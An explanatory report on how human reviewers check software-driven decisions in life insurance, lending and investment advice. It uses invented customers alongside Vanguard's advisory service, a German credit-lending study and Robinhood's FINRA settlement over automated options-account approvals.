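# Human review of AI-assisted advice and customer decisions in insurance, banking and investment services

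## Where people and software share customer decisions

Hybrid distribution is the sale of financial products, or advice on them, through a combination of digital channels and human intermediaries. An intermediary is an agent, broker, bank adviser or investment adviser who stands between the firm that provides a product and the customer who buys it. A customer may compare policies on a website, ask a chatbot questions and then sign with a person whose screen already shows the software's results. Insurers, banks and investment firms all sell this way. At some point the intermediary has to decide whether to pass on the software's results or change them.

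The European Economic Area had 818,128 registered insurance intermediaries in 2024, down from 834,360 in 2022, according to VersicherungsJournal's *EU-Aufsicht lobt deutschen Versicherungsvertrieb* (2026). The figures come from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, which warns that countries count intermediaries differently. Digital selling has advanced most in simple products such as motor and travel cover. *EIOPA's Third IDD Report* (Lehtmets, 2026), a newsletter summary of the same EIOPA work, notes that life insurance still relies heavily on face-to-face advice and that digital-only channels lag well behind physical and hybrid ones. A life insurance application is therefore a good example of people and software working together.

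### One application, three outputs

Denise, an invented customer, is 58. She has ten years left on a mortgage of €120,000 and an adult daughter with a disability who depends on her. One evening she starts an application on an insurer's website. She enters her age, the size of the mortgage, that she does not smoke, and the tablets she takes, including a beta-blocker. The website recommends a ten-year term policy, which pays out only if she dies within those ten years. She then reaches a question about past heart investigations, is unsure whether a scan that found nothing counts, and requests a call. The next morning an agent opens her half-finished form and completes it with her over the phone. The software accepts her at one and a half times the standard price. A panel on the agent's screen, which Denise cannot see, suggests also offering her critical illness cover, which pays a lump sum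 if a doctor diagnoses her with one of the diseases listed in the policy.

An automated output is anything the software produces about a customer. Denise's application has produced a product recommendation, a decision by the insurer and a prompt to the agent. These differ mainly in who can change them.

The recommendation is a judgement about whether a policy suits Denise, so it depends on facts about her life. The form included her mortgage but had no place to record her daughter. A ten-year policy suits the mortgage, but it expires when Denise is 68 and her daughter will still need support. The agent can instead recommend another policy, perhaps one that pays whenever she dies. EU law requires a proposed insurance contract to match what the customer says she wants and needs (the demands and needs test). Investments are subject to a stricter check against the client's knowledge, finances,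 aims and tolerance for risk (the suitability assessment).

The insurer's decision to accept, price or refuse an application is different. Suppose the higher price came from the beta-blocker. Doctors prescribe beta-blockers for heart disease, but also for migraine, which is why Denise takes hers. An underwriter, the insurer's specialist in assessing risks, can change the price. The agent usually can't, and can only find out about the migraine and send that information to the insurer. "Review" here means that a person examines an automated output and is able to change it, so an agent who reads the price aloud and answers questions about it has not reviewed it. An override is a review that replaces the output with a different one.

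Only the agent sees the prompt, so he can ignore it and Denise will never know it existed. If its developers trained it on past sales, it predicts what a woman like her will buy, which may have little to do with what she lacks. The typical European intermediary also earns commission rather than a fee, according to VersicherungsJournal. The agent is freer to reject this output than either of the others, but he has the least reason to, because both the prompt and his pay encourage him to sell.

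American data show that firms treat these outputs differently in practice. In 2023, regulators from fourteen US states asked life insurers how much each of their models determined the result. *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the US association of state insurance regulators (NAIC), sorts the models into automation (no person intervenes), augmentation (the model suggests an answer and a person decides) and support (the model supplies information without suggesting an answer).

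| Use of the model | Automation | Augmentation | Support | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated approval or denial | 29 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| Underwriting risk class | 29 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Direct online sales | 4 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Offers to existing customers | 3 | 37 | 10 | 0 |

Software mostly decided acceptance and risk class without a person, but for offers to existing customers it mostly advised a person who then decided. The counts are three years old and include fairly simple statistical models, so they are better evidence of this pattern than of present levels. They also show who makes the decision, but not how often that person departs from the software's suggestion. Augmentation therefore includes agents who accept every prompt as well as those who think about each one.

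### Where a person can enter

In the most obvious arrangement, a person reviews every case before the customer sees the result. If the agent talks to Denise and must approve the recommendation before she sees it, the daughter may come up, and the agent can change the policy before Denise has paid anything. This is the best chance of catching a fact that nobody thought to put on the form. It depends on the conversation, because an agent who only compares the form with the recommendation will find that they agree. A reviewer who sees one case at a time also cannot easily spot a pattern. If the software overcharges every migraine patient, each price looks plausible by itself.

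Reviewing every case is also expensive, and more time with a person does not reliably lead to a better result. When EIOPA (2026) presented its third report on the Insurance Distribution Directive, the EU law on selling insurance, it described a mystery shopping exercise, in which testers pose as customers. Longer and more detailed sales sessions did not produce offers that matched the shoppers' profiles better. These were ordinary sales sessions, so the finding applies only partly to human review of software, but it is evidence against assuming that a thorough process leads to a well-matched product.

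Referral is cheaper. The software passes a case to a person when the case meets a set condition, such as a sum insured above some limit, two answers that contradict each other or a drug on a list. The condition can also concern the customer's circumstances. In October 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good practice, including a firm whose chatbot uses a live list of signs of vulnerability to flag customers who may need a human adviser (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). In Denise's case the beta-blocker could trigger a referral, and an underwriter who asked about it would learn of the migraine, but nothing about the daughter would trigger one. Referral catches the difficulties that somebody foresaw when writing the conditions and misses any other kind of mistake. The firm learns nothing about the cases that were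 never referred unless it reviews them later.

A checker who reviews a sample of finished cases can find patterns that no single case shows, for instance that migraine patients pay too much or that one agent sells critical illness cover to nearly everyone over 55. By then Denise has already signed, and unless her file is in the sample, the firm may fix the fault for future customers and never return to her.

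Random checks can also miss rare errors. If a share *p* of cases contains an error and the checker draws *n* cases at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When one case in 200 contains an error, a sample of 100 has about a 39% chance of containing at least one, and it takes roughly 600 cases to reach 95%. The checker must then recognise the error. Drawing more heavily from the cases most likely to go wrong helps, provided the firm knows which those are.

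Sampling also needs records of which cases the software handled. In the NAIC survey, 55 of 94 companies said they did not track contracts issued with the help of models separately from those that went through full underwriting, although the regulators' staff thought they were probably tracking this by other means. Some firms expect to rely more on this kind of checking in future. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, in discussions in late 2025, participants from banks and insurers found the idea of a human in the loop harder to apply to AI systems that can act by themselves. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

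The remaining check is the customer's own objection. Denise knows better than anyone why she takes a beta-blocker, and if the insurer tells her that it raised her price, she can explain why in a sentence. An objection brings in information that no file contains, and it costs the firm nothing until someone complains. But customers can object only to what they can see. Denise does not know the standard price, and the ten-year policy will look fine to her until it runs out. Customers whom the software wrongly refuses may go elsewhere without objecting, and those it charges too little have no reason to complain.

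Customers also need a way to challenge a decision or correct the data behind it. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no person plays a real part. In the American survey, 46% of companies let consumers correct pricing and underwriting data that federal credit-reporting law did not already cover (Gaffney, 2023, *2023 Life Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, the regulators' covering memorandum). Medical data were an exception, since most companies that answered about them had a dispute process, so Denise would have had a better chance than a customer with a wrong credit score.

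### How a reviewer goes wrong

Each of these arrangements assumes that the person, once involved, improves the result. Two tendencies work against that.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output, or the lack of one, without enough checking. One form is following a wrong output, as when Denise mentions her daughter on the phone and the agent carries on with the ten-year policy already on his screen. The other is missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when no warning appears beside the beta-blocker and the agent assumes there is nothing to ask about. Referral especially encourages the second form, because people who know that the software refers difficult cases to them come to treat every other case as easy.

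Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount an automated output even when it is better than one's own judgement. Suppose the same agent once saw the software reject a plainly healthy client. He now distrusts its recommendations for anyone with a heart scan on file. When it recommends a suitable product for such a client, he substitutes his own favourite, which suits the client less well.

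The same agent can easily defer to the software too readily in some cases and override it too readily in others. Agents defer when they are in a hurry, when they have no view of their own, or when disagreeing means filling in a form and explaining themselves to a manager. They override when the case touches something they feel they know, or resembles an error they remember. Neither habit depends on whether the software is right in the case at hand. To judge that, agents would need to know where it tends to fail, and few people learn this from handling one case at a time, especially if they never hear how their overrides turned out.

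An agent who both accepts wrong recommendations and overrides sound ones is hard to spot from outside, because he may override about as often as the software errs. Suppose the software gets 10 out of 100 recommendations wrong and the agent overrides 10, but only 2 of his overrides fall on the wrong recommendations. Then 8 errors get through, and he has replaced 8 sound recommendations with worse ones. Customers end up with 16 bad recommendations, instead of the 10 they would have had without him. A manager who tells agents to trust the software less may reduce the errors that get through but increase the needless changes, and telling them to trust it more carries the opposite risk. Experiments can measure how strong the two tendencies are among actual bankers and lenders.

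### How far the software has spread

The best recent figures on European insurers are in EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), which covers 347 firms in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds of them already use generative AI, software that produces text or speech. Another 23% or so plan to use it within three years, according to a law firm's summary, *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026).

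Internal tasks, such as extracting data from medical reports or drafting emails, make up 64% of the AI uses that insurers reported to EIOPA (2026). The other 36% are customer-facing tools such as chatbots, and Lehtmets puts 75% of these at the proof-of-concept stage. This suggests that about 9% of reported uses are both customer-facing and past the trial stage.

However, Denise's insurer probably priced her policy with an older predictive model rather than generative AI. Insurers have long used such models for pricing, and surveys of generative AI alone don't count them. EIOPA found in 2024 that 50% of Europe's non-life insurers and 24% of its life insurers used AI of some kind. In the United States, 86 of the 93 health insurers in a survey by NAIC (2025) used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it. That is a broad measure, and a narrower question gives a lower figure. Lisay reports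 in *AI adoption accelerates in life insurance underwriting* that Pacific Life, an American insurer, surveyed more than 100 underwriting and insurance executives in 2026. About 20% described AI as fully integrated into daily work, and another 24% regularly used it to support decisions.

British figures cover banks and investment firms as well as insurers. In the survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026, 86% of 196 firms reported using AI. The 2024 figure was 75%, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. Insurers had the highest rate of any sector in 2024, at 95%, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

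In the newer survey, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out several steps towards a goal on their own. Most of these agents recommend an action and leave a person to decide and act, and only 2% of respondents gave any of them broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected AI agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

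## Vanguard's advice service: dividing work between software and advisers

Vanguard, one of the largest American investment companies, sells an automated investment service in two versions. In both, software chooses and manages a portfolio of funds. Digital Advisor, launched in 2019, offers little else besides online planning tools. It held $31 billion in June 2026, according to Vanguard's *Building on our low cost investor first legacy*. Personal Advisor, launched in 2022, uses the same software and also lets clients talk to one of the firm's financial advisers.

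Vanguard (2024) explains how both versions work in the brochure that US rules require investment advisers to give their clients. The brochure is from September 2024, so the fees and minimums may have changed.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

Ray, an invented client, is 57, wants to retire at 67 and has $200,000 in a Vanguard brokerage account, which is above the $50,000 minimum for Personal Advisor. On the website he enters his age, when he expects to retire, whether he has a partner, and what he earns, saves and expects to spend. He also answers questions about risk. The website then suggests a label on a five-step scale from very conservative to very aggressive, and Ray decides which label to use. An algorithm turns his answers into a glide path, a schedule for moving money from shares into bonds as retirement approaches. It then proposes funds, typically four Vanguard index funds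 that cover American and foreign shares and bonds. If Ray already owns other investments, the software estimates whether the tax on selling them would outweigh the savings from the lower running costs of Vanguard's funds, and recommends keeping or selling them accordingly.

Ray sees the proposed portfolio before he enrols, and he can either talk to an adviser first or enrol online without a call. Under the service agreement, enrolling is also an order to sell any holdings that do not fit the recommended mix. Vanguard then manages the account according to the goals he entered, and he can no longer trade in it himself. On most trading days, the algorithm checks whether the portfolio has drifted too far from its target and trades if it has.

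Ray can therefore go from questionnaire to invested portfolio without speaking to anyone. He can book a call whenever he likes, and one of a team of advisers will ring him. Members of workplace retirement plans get their own adviser if they have $500,000 or more in the service. At 2024 rates, access to advisers roughly doubled the yearly fee, from 0.15% to 0.30% of the portfolio after Vanguard credited back what it earned on its own funds. For Ray, that raises the fee from $300 to $600 a year.

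### What the adviser may change

Vanguard's *Advisor Client Relationship Summary (Form CRS)* (2025), a short disclosure for customers, describes the adviser's role as helping the client "refine your investment plan and goal(s)". She can therefore change the portfolio at least indirectly. If she persuades Ray that he will probably have to retire at 62, or that he would panic if his savings fell by a third, he can change his answers and the algorithm will recalculate. Vanguard does not state in the summary whether she may also replace the portfolio without changing his answers. It also gives no figures on how many clients book a call, or how often a call changes anything.

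There is a case for not letting advisers change the portfolio. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites research on Canadian households in which advisers' own characteristics, such as their investment preferences, explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' age, risk tolerance or time horizon did. Those advisers built the portfolios themselves rather than reviewing an algorithm's, so the comparison with Vanguard is loose. Still, if Vanguard's advisers could freely change the algorithm's portfolios, two clients with the same needs might well get different investments because they had different advisers.

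An adviser can probably help most with the software's inputs. Suppose Ray has another $300,000 with a different broker, all in shares of his employer. He can enter that account on Vanguard's website, and the software will include it when it forecasts his retirement. But the forecast assumes that outside accounts hold a similar mix of investments to the one Vanguard manages, and the outside account has no effect on the portfolio Vanguard recommends. An adviser who asked where the rest of his money was would notice almost at once that his salary and three-fifths of his savings depend on one company. She could not give him specific recommendations for the other account, since the service does not cover it, but she could explain the danger and ask whether he still wanted the same level of risk in his Vanguard account.

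For that to happen, Ray has to call. Clients call about problems they know they have, such as a fall in the market or an unexpected bill, and Ray doesn't know that his employer's shares are a problem. The older Vanguard service, now called Personal Advisor Select, required every new client to make an appointment with an adviser. Making the call optional saves time for clients whose affairs are simple, but clients who wrongly think their affairs are simple may not call.

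The algorithm's frequent checks do not make up for this, because they compare the portfolio with the target without testing whether the target is still right. Vanguard asks Ray at least once a year whether his circumstances have changed. If he does not answer, it assumes that they haven't, although it reserves the right to remove him from the service. The brochure gives an example of what can go wrong in between. A client who is saving for a large purchase withdraws the money, makes the purchase and forgets to update his goal on the website, so the software goes on investing as if he still needed the full amount.

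An adviser might also tell Ray that he does not need the service. Vanguard acknowledges that the recommended portfolio sometimes matches one of its target retirement funds, which combine the same kinds of index fund in a single product and generally cost less. But advisers may have an incentive not to say so. The SEC, America's securities regulator, found that from August 2020 to December 2023 Vanguard used bonuses, pay rises and sometimes promotions to reward advisers on the older service for recommending that clients join and stay. It also found that Vanguard had not properly disclosed this conflict, partly because some of its disclosures contradicted each other. Vanguard states in the 2025 summary that advisers earn nothing for recommending particular securities, but that some receive variable pay, which creates conflicts of interest.

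### What advisers add to an automated portfolio

The older service also provides some of the best evidence on what these advisers achieve. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) followed clients who had previously managed their own investments and used the service between January 2014 and March 2018. (Greig works for Vanguard.) The algorithm drew up a financial plan and managed the portfolio. The adviser explained the plan, completed the enrolment and stayed available afterwards, including for questions about cash flow, tax and estate planning. This is more help than most automated services offer, since Feng and colleagues describe them as largely limited to managing investments.

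Clients who choose an adviser usually differ from those who don't, which makes the adviser's effect hard to measure. Vanguard, however, assigned clients to advisers according to workload, which is close to random assignment. The researchers checked that, after allowing for workload, advisers who had kept more clients in the past were no more likely to receive new ones. They then rated each adviser by how many of the adviser's clients stayed with the service, leaving out the client whose behaviour they wanted to predict.

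In calm markets, clients of high-retention advisers were about 23% less likely to quit than clients of low-retention advisers. Advisers made more difference when markets were turbulent.

Greig and colleagues explain this with a model of a client who does not know how good the algorithm is. She begins with a guess, *m*₀, about how far the service will outperform the investments she would otherwise hold. Her confidence in that guess is *τ*₀. After one period she sees the actual result, *y*, which is partly luck, and *τ*ᵧ measures how informative such a result is. Her new estimate is an average of the two, weighted by confidence:

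*m*₁ = (*τ*₀*m*₀ + *τ*ᵧ*y*) / (*τ*₀ + *τ*ᵧ)

The client quits if *m*₁ falls below a threshold, *φ*, with some random variation between clients. The threshold is the minimum advantage she requires to use an automated service, so it is higher for someone who dislikes dealing with software.

Suppose a client expects the service to beat her alternative by 4 percentage points, but it does 10 points worse. If she gives her guess and the result equal weight, her new estimate of the advantage is −3 points. If an adviser has explained the service well enough for her to give her guess nine times as much weight as the result, her estimate is 2.6. If she quits when her estimate falls below 1, she quits in the first case and stays in the second, although the algorithm and its returns are the same in both.

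An adviser could keep a client by making her more optimistic about returns, making her more confident in her initial guess about them, or making the service less unpleasant to use. The estimates fit a model in which a high-retention adviser removes over 90% of the effect of the client's initial uncertainty about returns. This would explain why advisers matter most in turbulent markets, when uncertain clients react most strongly to bad news. To separate optimism from dislike of the software, the paper looks at experienced clients, who have seen enough returns that their initial guess matters little. High-retention advisers still reduced quitting among them by about 21%, nearly as much as among all clients, so dislike of the software probably accounts for most of the difference in calm markets. The paper is a draft that does not yet estimate the full model, so the split between these causes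 is less certain than the difference in quitting.

This is good evidence that advisers affect whether clients stay, but not that they correct mistakes. In the model, advisers cannot affect the portfolio's true returns, which matches how the service worked. The model also allows for advisers who keep clients through salesmanship without telling them anything useful. Staying often helps a client, especially one who would otherwise sell in a panic after a crash. But if the portfolio is wrong for Ray, an adviser who is good at reassuring him will keep him in it for longer. Vanguard also later rewarded advisers for retaining clients, according to the SEC, although that pay system began more than two years after the study's data end. Because every client in the study had an adviser, the study can compare advisers who were better and worse at retaining clients, but it cannot show how clients would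 fare without one.

### A traffic light for loans

Banks often give the reviewer more power over fewer cases. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by a Berlin research institute, draws on interviews with people who work in lending. A credit bureau typically supplies a score based on data such as the applicant's income, debts and repayment history. The bank's own system combines the score with other information and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The bank approves the loan if the signal is green and refuses it if the signal is red. Yellow means the result is unclear, so a risk analyst examines the applicant's finances and makes the final decision. Most of these systems still follow fixed if-then rules and do not learn from data.

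The customer mostly deals with front-desk staff, who take the application, explain it and help the customer avoid mistakes on the form. They can see the credit score but have no authority to change a clear green or red result. Like Vanguard's advisers, they affect the outcome mainly through the information entered into the system. If a customer enters her monthly income as her yearly income, the person at the desk may be the only one who notices, because the system will probably just give a red result.

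A yellow signal marks cases that fall between the bank's limits for approval and refusal. It makes sense for analysts to focus on these cases if the system's mistakes cluster there, as they often will when a small change in someone's finances would change the result. But the system can also be wrong about a case that looks clear. Parents on leave have a temporarily low income, so they may look unable to afford a mortgage that they could comfortably repay once they return to work. One bank adviser told HIIG that he would never have expected to be able to offer such a couple a mortgage until he asked a caseworker, who told him to process the application manually. If he had been less curious or in more of a hurry, the couple might not have got the loan.

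Wrong approvals can pass just as easily. A customer who knows her employer is about to close, but does not mention it, may receive a green signal based on last year's salary. An employee at the desk might hear about it in conversation, but his formal role in a green case is to advise and coordinate, and he may also want to complete the sale.

HIIG found that no person or institution involved had a full view of the process. Some employees did not know whether their system used fixed rules or AI, or what its limits were. HIIG warns that these employees may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much. Analysts face this problem even though they have the authority to decide. An analyst who sees only that an application turned yellow has to guess the reason, and may spend her time on the wrong part of the file. If she knows that it turned yellow because income fell suddenly,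 she can ask why it fell.

HIIG argues that human judgement is indispensable in special cases, and the mortgage example makes this plausible. But it gives no figures on how many applications are marked yellow, how often analysts depart from the score or whether the loans they approve are repaid. The study is therefore more useful as a description of who can change what than as evidence that analysts decide better than the system.

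### Referral in life insurance

Life insurers can refer cases to an underwriter for many reasons besides an unclear score. Underwriting software typically starts with the standard price for the customer's age and adds a percentage for each extra risk. The total determines whether the insurer accepts the customer at the standard price, charges more or refuses. Other rules send an application to an underwriter regardless of the total, for instance when the customer has a condition the software cannot price.

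Denise pays extra because she takes a beta-blocker, which she uses for migraine. The insurer could ask on the form why applicants take the drug, and the software could apply different rules to migraine and heart disease. This would correct Denise's price without referring her or anyone else on the drug to an underwriter. When an insurer can foresee an ambiguity and list the likely answers, adding a question to the form is usually better than sending the case to a person.

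Her doubt about whether to report the heart scan is harder to resolve. If the form accepts only yes or no, she has to guess, and the software will treat her guess like any other answer. A "not sure" option would let the insurer refer her. Few customers will request a call, as she did, so the form has to give them a way to say they are unsure.

The software cannot detect some errors. If a man leaves out his heart disease but answers everything else consistently, his application looks the same as a healthy man's. The insurer may discover the omission only when his family makes a claim, and only then do they learn that the policy may not pay. An excessive charge for a mild condition can go unnoticed for even longer, because it never leads to a claim that someone investigates.

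An insurer's referral rate, the share of applications that go to an underwriter, is a poor measure of such errors. Two hypothetical insurers each receive 1,000 applications and refer 200. At both, the software would decide 50 of the 1,000 wrongly. The first insurer refers mainly on unclear medical answers, and its referrals include 35 of the 50 errors. The second refers mainly on large sums insured, and its referrals include only 10. Even if the underwriters correct every error they see, 15 wrong decisions remain among the first insurer's 800 automatic cases and 40 among the second's. Both refer 20% of applications, but the second's customers are more than twice as likely to receive a wrong decision.

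The second insurer may have a reason for its choice, since a mistake on a large policy costs more. But neither insurer can know how many errors it misses unless it also checks a sample of the automatic cases against information the software did not see, such as a doctor's records. Without that check, it is also hard to tell why a referral rate is falling. The insurer may have written better questions, so that fewer cases need an underwriter, or it may have loosened its conditions and stopped reviewing cases that still need one.

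## Robinhood's automated approval of options accounts

Robinhood is an American online broker whose customers choose their own investments, mostly on a phone. When it began offering options in December 2017, it used software to decide which customers could trade them. In June 2021 it settled with FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, which found that Robinhood had approved thousands of customers without proper checks. FINRA's rules require a qualified supervisor to approve an options account, whereas a life insurer can often let software accept a customer without anyone looking at the case.

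### Why a supervisor must approve the account

An option is the right to buy or sell an investment, typically 100 shares, at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a customer pays $200 for the right to buy 100 shares at $50 each. If the price never rises above $50, he loses only the $200. If the woman who sold him that right does not own the shares, her possible loss has no limit, because the share price can keep rising. If it reaches $90, she has to buy the shares for $9,000 and sell them to him for $5,000, losing $3,800 after counting the $200 she received.

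FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-15*, a 2021 reminder to brokers, traces the approval rules to a 1978 study of the options markets. The study recommended that brokers collect enough information to judge whether options suit a customer, and that supervisors review the accounts. The current rule requires a broker to approve or reject each customer before accepting their first options order. The broker must ask about the customer's knowledge, investment experience, age, finances and aims, and can approve them for some kinds of trade but not others. For example, it might let a customer buy options but not sell them without owning the shares.

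The broker must do this even if it never recommends an investment. Customers who trade on their own have no adviser to check whether they understand what they are buying, so the approval may be the only time anyone considers this before they start trading.

A Registered Options Principal, a supervisor with a specific qualification in options, usually approves the account. A branch manager without that qualification may approve it first, but a qualified supervisor must then confirm or reverse the decision within ten business days.

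The rules also give the customer a chance to correct mistakes in his details. The broker must send him the details within 15 days of approving the account, unless they already appear in the account agreement. If he does not reply, the broker may treat them as correct. This can catch a typing error, but a customer who exaggerated his experience to get approval is unlikely to admit it.

### What FINRA found

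Robinhood had two types of options account, Level 2 and Level 3, according to *Consent Order Robinhood Financial LLC* (2023), a settlement with California. Level 3 allowed more complex trades, such as spreads, in which a customer buys one option and sells another. Robinhood internally called the programs that approved customers "option account approval bots".

FINRA found that these programs often approved customers whose information was inconsistent or illogical, and that the firm's supervisors exercised only limited oversight. Some of the customers did not meet Robinhood's own conditions for trading options, and others had accounts with warning signs that options might not be appropriate for them. FINRA's announcement puts the combined total at "thousands" and gives no separate figures for the two groups.

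In August 2021, two months after the settlement, FINRA began to examine how other brokers approved options accounts. FINRA (2022) published questions for brokers to consider, with examples of applicants' answers that should make brokers suspicious. A 21-year-old claims ten years of experience in trading options, a 20-year-old student claims an annual income of $300,000, and a third applicant ticks every investment objective on the form. These examples illustrate the kind of contradiction at issue, but FINRA does not attribute them to Robinhood.

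FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million in restitution. These sanctions covered several failures, and FINRA did not set a separate fine for the options approvals, so the fine is a poor measure of how much harm the approval software did. More than $7 million of the restitution was for customers who lost money because of false or misleading information from Robinhood, and the rest was for losses during system outages. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings. In a separate case in 2025, FINRA fined two Robinhood companies $26 million and ordered $3.75 million in restitution for failures in money-laundering controls, supervision and disclosure.

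Robinhood's approval of options accounts was a separate problem from the information it showed customers after they had started trading. One customer wrote, in a note found after his death, that he did not understand how he could have bought securities with borrowed money, because he believed he had not turned that feature on. FINRA also found that Robinhood had shown him and some other customers inaccurate negative cash balances. A supervisor who reviewed applications more carefully might have kept some people out of options trading, but could not have corrected those balances.

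### Which faults a reviewer could have caught

Robinhood approved customers for options trading who did not meet its own conditions. One possible cause is a mismatch between written policy and software. For example, a broker's policy might require three years of experience for its riskiest trades while the software accepts anyone with one year. A supervisor who compares each application with the policy will spot the mistake, but she will have to correct it in every case until someone changes the software. It takes less work to test the software before it is used on real customers, with invented applicants that include some who fall just short of each condition. Whatever the cause at Robinhood, a test of the whole process would have been a good way to look for it.

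The policy itself may also be too lax. If the broker asks for only one year of experience when customers need three, both the software and a diligent supervisor will approve people who should not be trading. To find this out, the broker has to check how customers fare after approval, for example whether those with little experience lose much more than the rest.

When an applicant's answers contradict each other, the software may apply every condition correctly and still approve him on false information. A program can catch simple contradictions, for example by subtracting an applicant's claimed years of experience from his age and flagging him if he would have had to start trading at 11. A person is more useful for finding out why answers conflict. A student who reports an income of $300,000 may have typed an extra zero, included his parents' income or sold a company. A supervisor can ask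 him, and reject the application if his explanation makes no sense.

A supervisor may still miss a false answer if she sees only one application. For example, Marcus, a hypothetical 22-year-old customer, applies for permission to make risky options trades and truthfully states that he has never traded options. The software rejects him. Ten minutes later he applies again, claiming three years of experience, and the software approves him. The second application looks ordinary by itself, since a 22-year-old could have opened an account at 19. The supervisor would probably approve it too, unless she saw the first application beside it.

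Even if she saw both applications, she might think Marcus had made a mistake on the first. Comparing many customers' applications gives better evidence. If 300 rejected customers apply again and 250 of them now claim exactly the three years the software requires, most have probably guessed the requirement. The broker can then question those customers and stop accepting immediate second attempts. FINRA asks brokers whether they compare rejected and resubmitted applications, whether a person reviews the later ones, and whether customers have to wait before applying again.

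Thin supervision allows all of these faults to continue, but a broker can discover that something is wrong by reviewing a random sample of approvals. If 2% of approvals contained an error that a supervisor would recognise, a sample of 200 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one. If Robinhood's errors were anywhere near that common and visible in the files, even modest checks should have revealed them. Someone would then need the power to suspend the software and reconsider the customers it had already approved. The broker cannot wait for complaints, because Marcus got what he asked for and may only learn that the approval was a mistake when he loses money.

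Reviewing every application would have caught many of the bad ones, but it would have taken a lot of supervisors' time. A broker that received one million applications a year and spent five minutes on each would need about 83,000 hours, or roughly 46 people working 1,800 hours a year. If software flagged 5% of applications and supervisors spent 15 minutes on each of those, the broker would need about seven people. Flagging is probably also better for dealing with contradictory answers, because supervisors have time to ask questions and know what to ask about. The broker would still need to review a sample of the other 95%.

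FINRA has not objected to automation as such. In its 2022 questions, it says that some brokers rely almost entirely on automated review, some use only manual review and some combine the two, and it does not rule out any of these approaches. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a qualified supervisor approve each account. A broker that relies on software would be unwise to assume that a supervisor's name on the procedure is enough to meet that requirement. Robinhood was not the only firm with problems in this area. FINRA's examination of other brokers, which it finished in August 2025, led to four formal enforcement actions.

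### Rules for brokers and investment advisers

FINRA's general supervision rule, Rule 3110, requires a broker to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed for its business. The options rule, Rule 2360, also requires the broker to approve accounts and keep reviewing customers' activity afterwards. According to FINRA, supervisors must be able to check whether trades fit the customer's aims and the type of trading the broker approved. The records must also let them examine the size and frequency of trades, profits and losses, and whether too much of the account depends on one investment. These later reviews matter most for customers like Marcus, whose trades may show that they have less experience than they claimed.

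The same rules apply to generative AI. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of an annual report on its oversight of brokers, suggests that firms keep records of prompts and outputs, note which version of a model they used and have people regularly check its outputs for errors or bias. If a firm discovers a fault, it can use the version records to find other customers who were affected. FINRA says that firms "may want to consider" these steps, so they are suggestions for meeting the existing rules, not a requirement that a person review each output.

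According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's report is dated 9 December 2025 and is the first in the series to discuss the risks of AI agents. The risks FINRA lists include agents acting without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended. FINRA advises firms to consider where a person should oversee an agent and which of its actions to restrict. It also warns that a long chain of steps can make the result hard to trace. A supervisor who sees only an agent's final recommendation may therefore have little idea where the agent went wrong. A later post, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, repeats that existing rules apply and creates no new ones.

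When a broker recommends an investment to an ordinary customer, an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest also requires the recommendation to be in the customer's best interest, whether a person or a program produced it. The rule does not cover trades that customers choose without a recommendation, though the options approval rules still protect Marcus on those trades. Regulation Best Interest can also apply if the broker recommends that he open the options account.

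Investment advisers have a broader duty under federal law to act in the client's interest throughout the relationship. This duty covers automated services such as Vanguard's, even if the client never talks to anyone. In 2017, the SEC's staff published guidance suggesting that automated advisers could warn clients when their answers seem inconsistent, or have software flag the answers for someone at the firm to follow up. Both measures would be inexpensive, though neither would have helped Ray, whose answers were consistent but left out how heavily he depended on his employer.

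No general federal rule for brokers or advisers requires a person to review every automated recommendation. The firm is responsible for the result and must be able to defend how it supervises the software. Human review may be part of that defence, but it does not relieve the firm of its duty if the reviewer lacks the time or information to disagree.

### Rules for insurers and lenders

American states do most of the regulation of insurance. The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023, sets out what state regulators expect from insurers that use AI in decisions about customers. It takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it, and it mainly explains how existing laws apply. The bulletin says insurers should have a written programme for governing their AI systems, with stricter controls where customers could suffer more harm. They should also consider, among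 other things, how far people take part in the final decision. The bulletin does not require a person to take part in every case, so an insurer with suitable controls could let software price a policy like Denise's.

The NAIC's model rule on annuities is more specific. An annuity is a contract that typically turns savings into a regular income, and a customer who buys the wrong one may have to pay heavily to get out. The 2020 version of the rule, which most states have adopted in some form, requires agents to act in the customer's best interest and insurers to have procedures to review each recommendation before they issue the contract.

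The insurer may carry out this review electronically, although the requirement sounds as if it calls for a human reviewer. The insurer may also use criteria to select which sales need a closer look, so this is a form of referral. For example, it could refer every customer over 75 who would have to give up an existing annuity, and let software clear the rest.

Federal law requires lenders to give refused loan applicants the main reasons, at least if they ask. This helps an applicant find an error, such as a wrong income figure, but it does not entitle her to have a person reconsider the decision.

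### Colorado's right to human review

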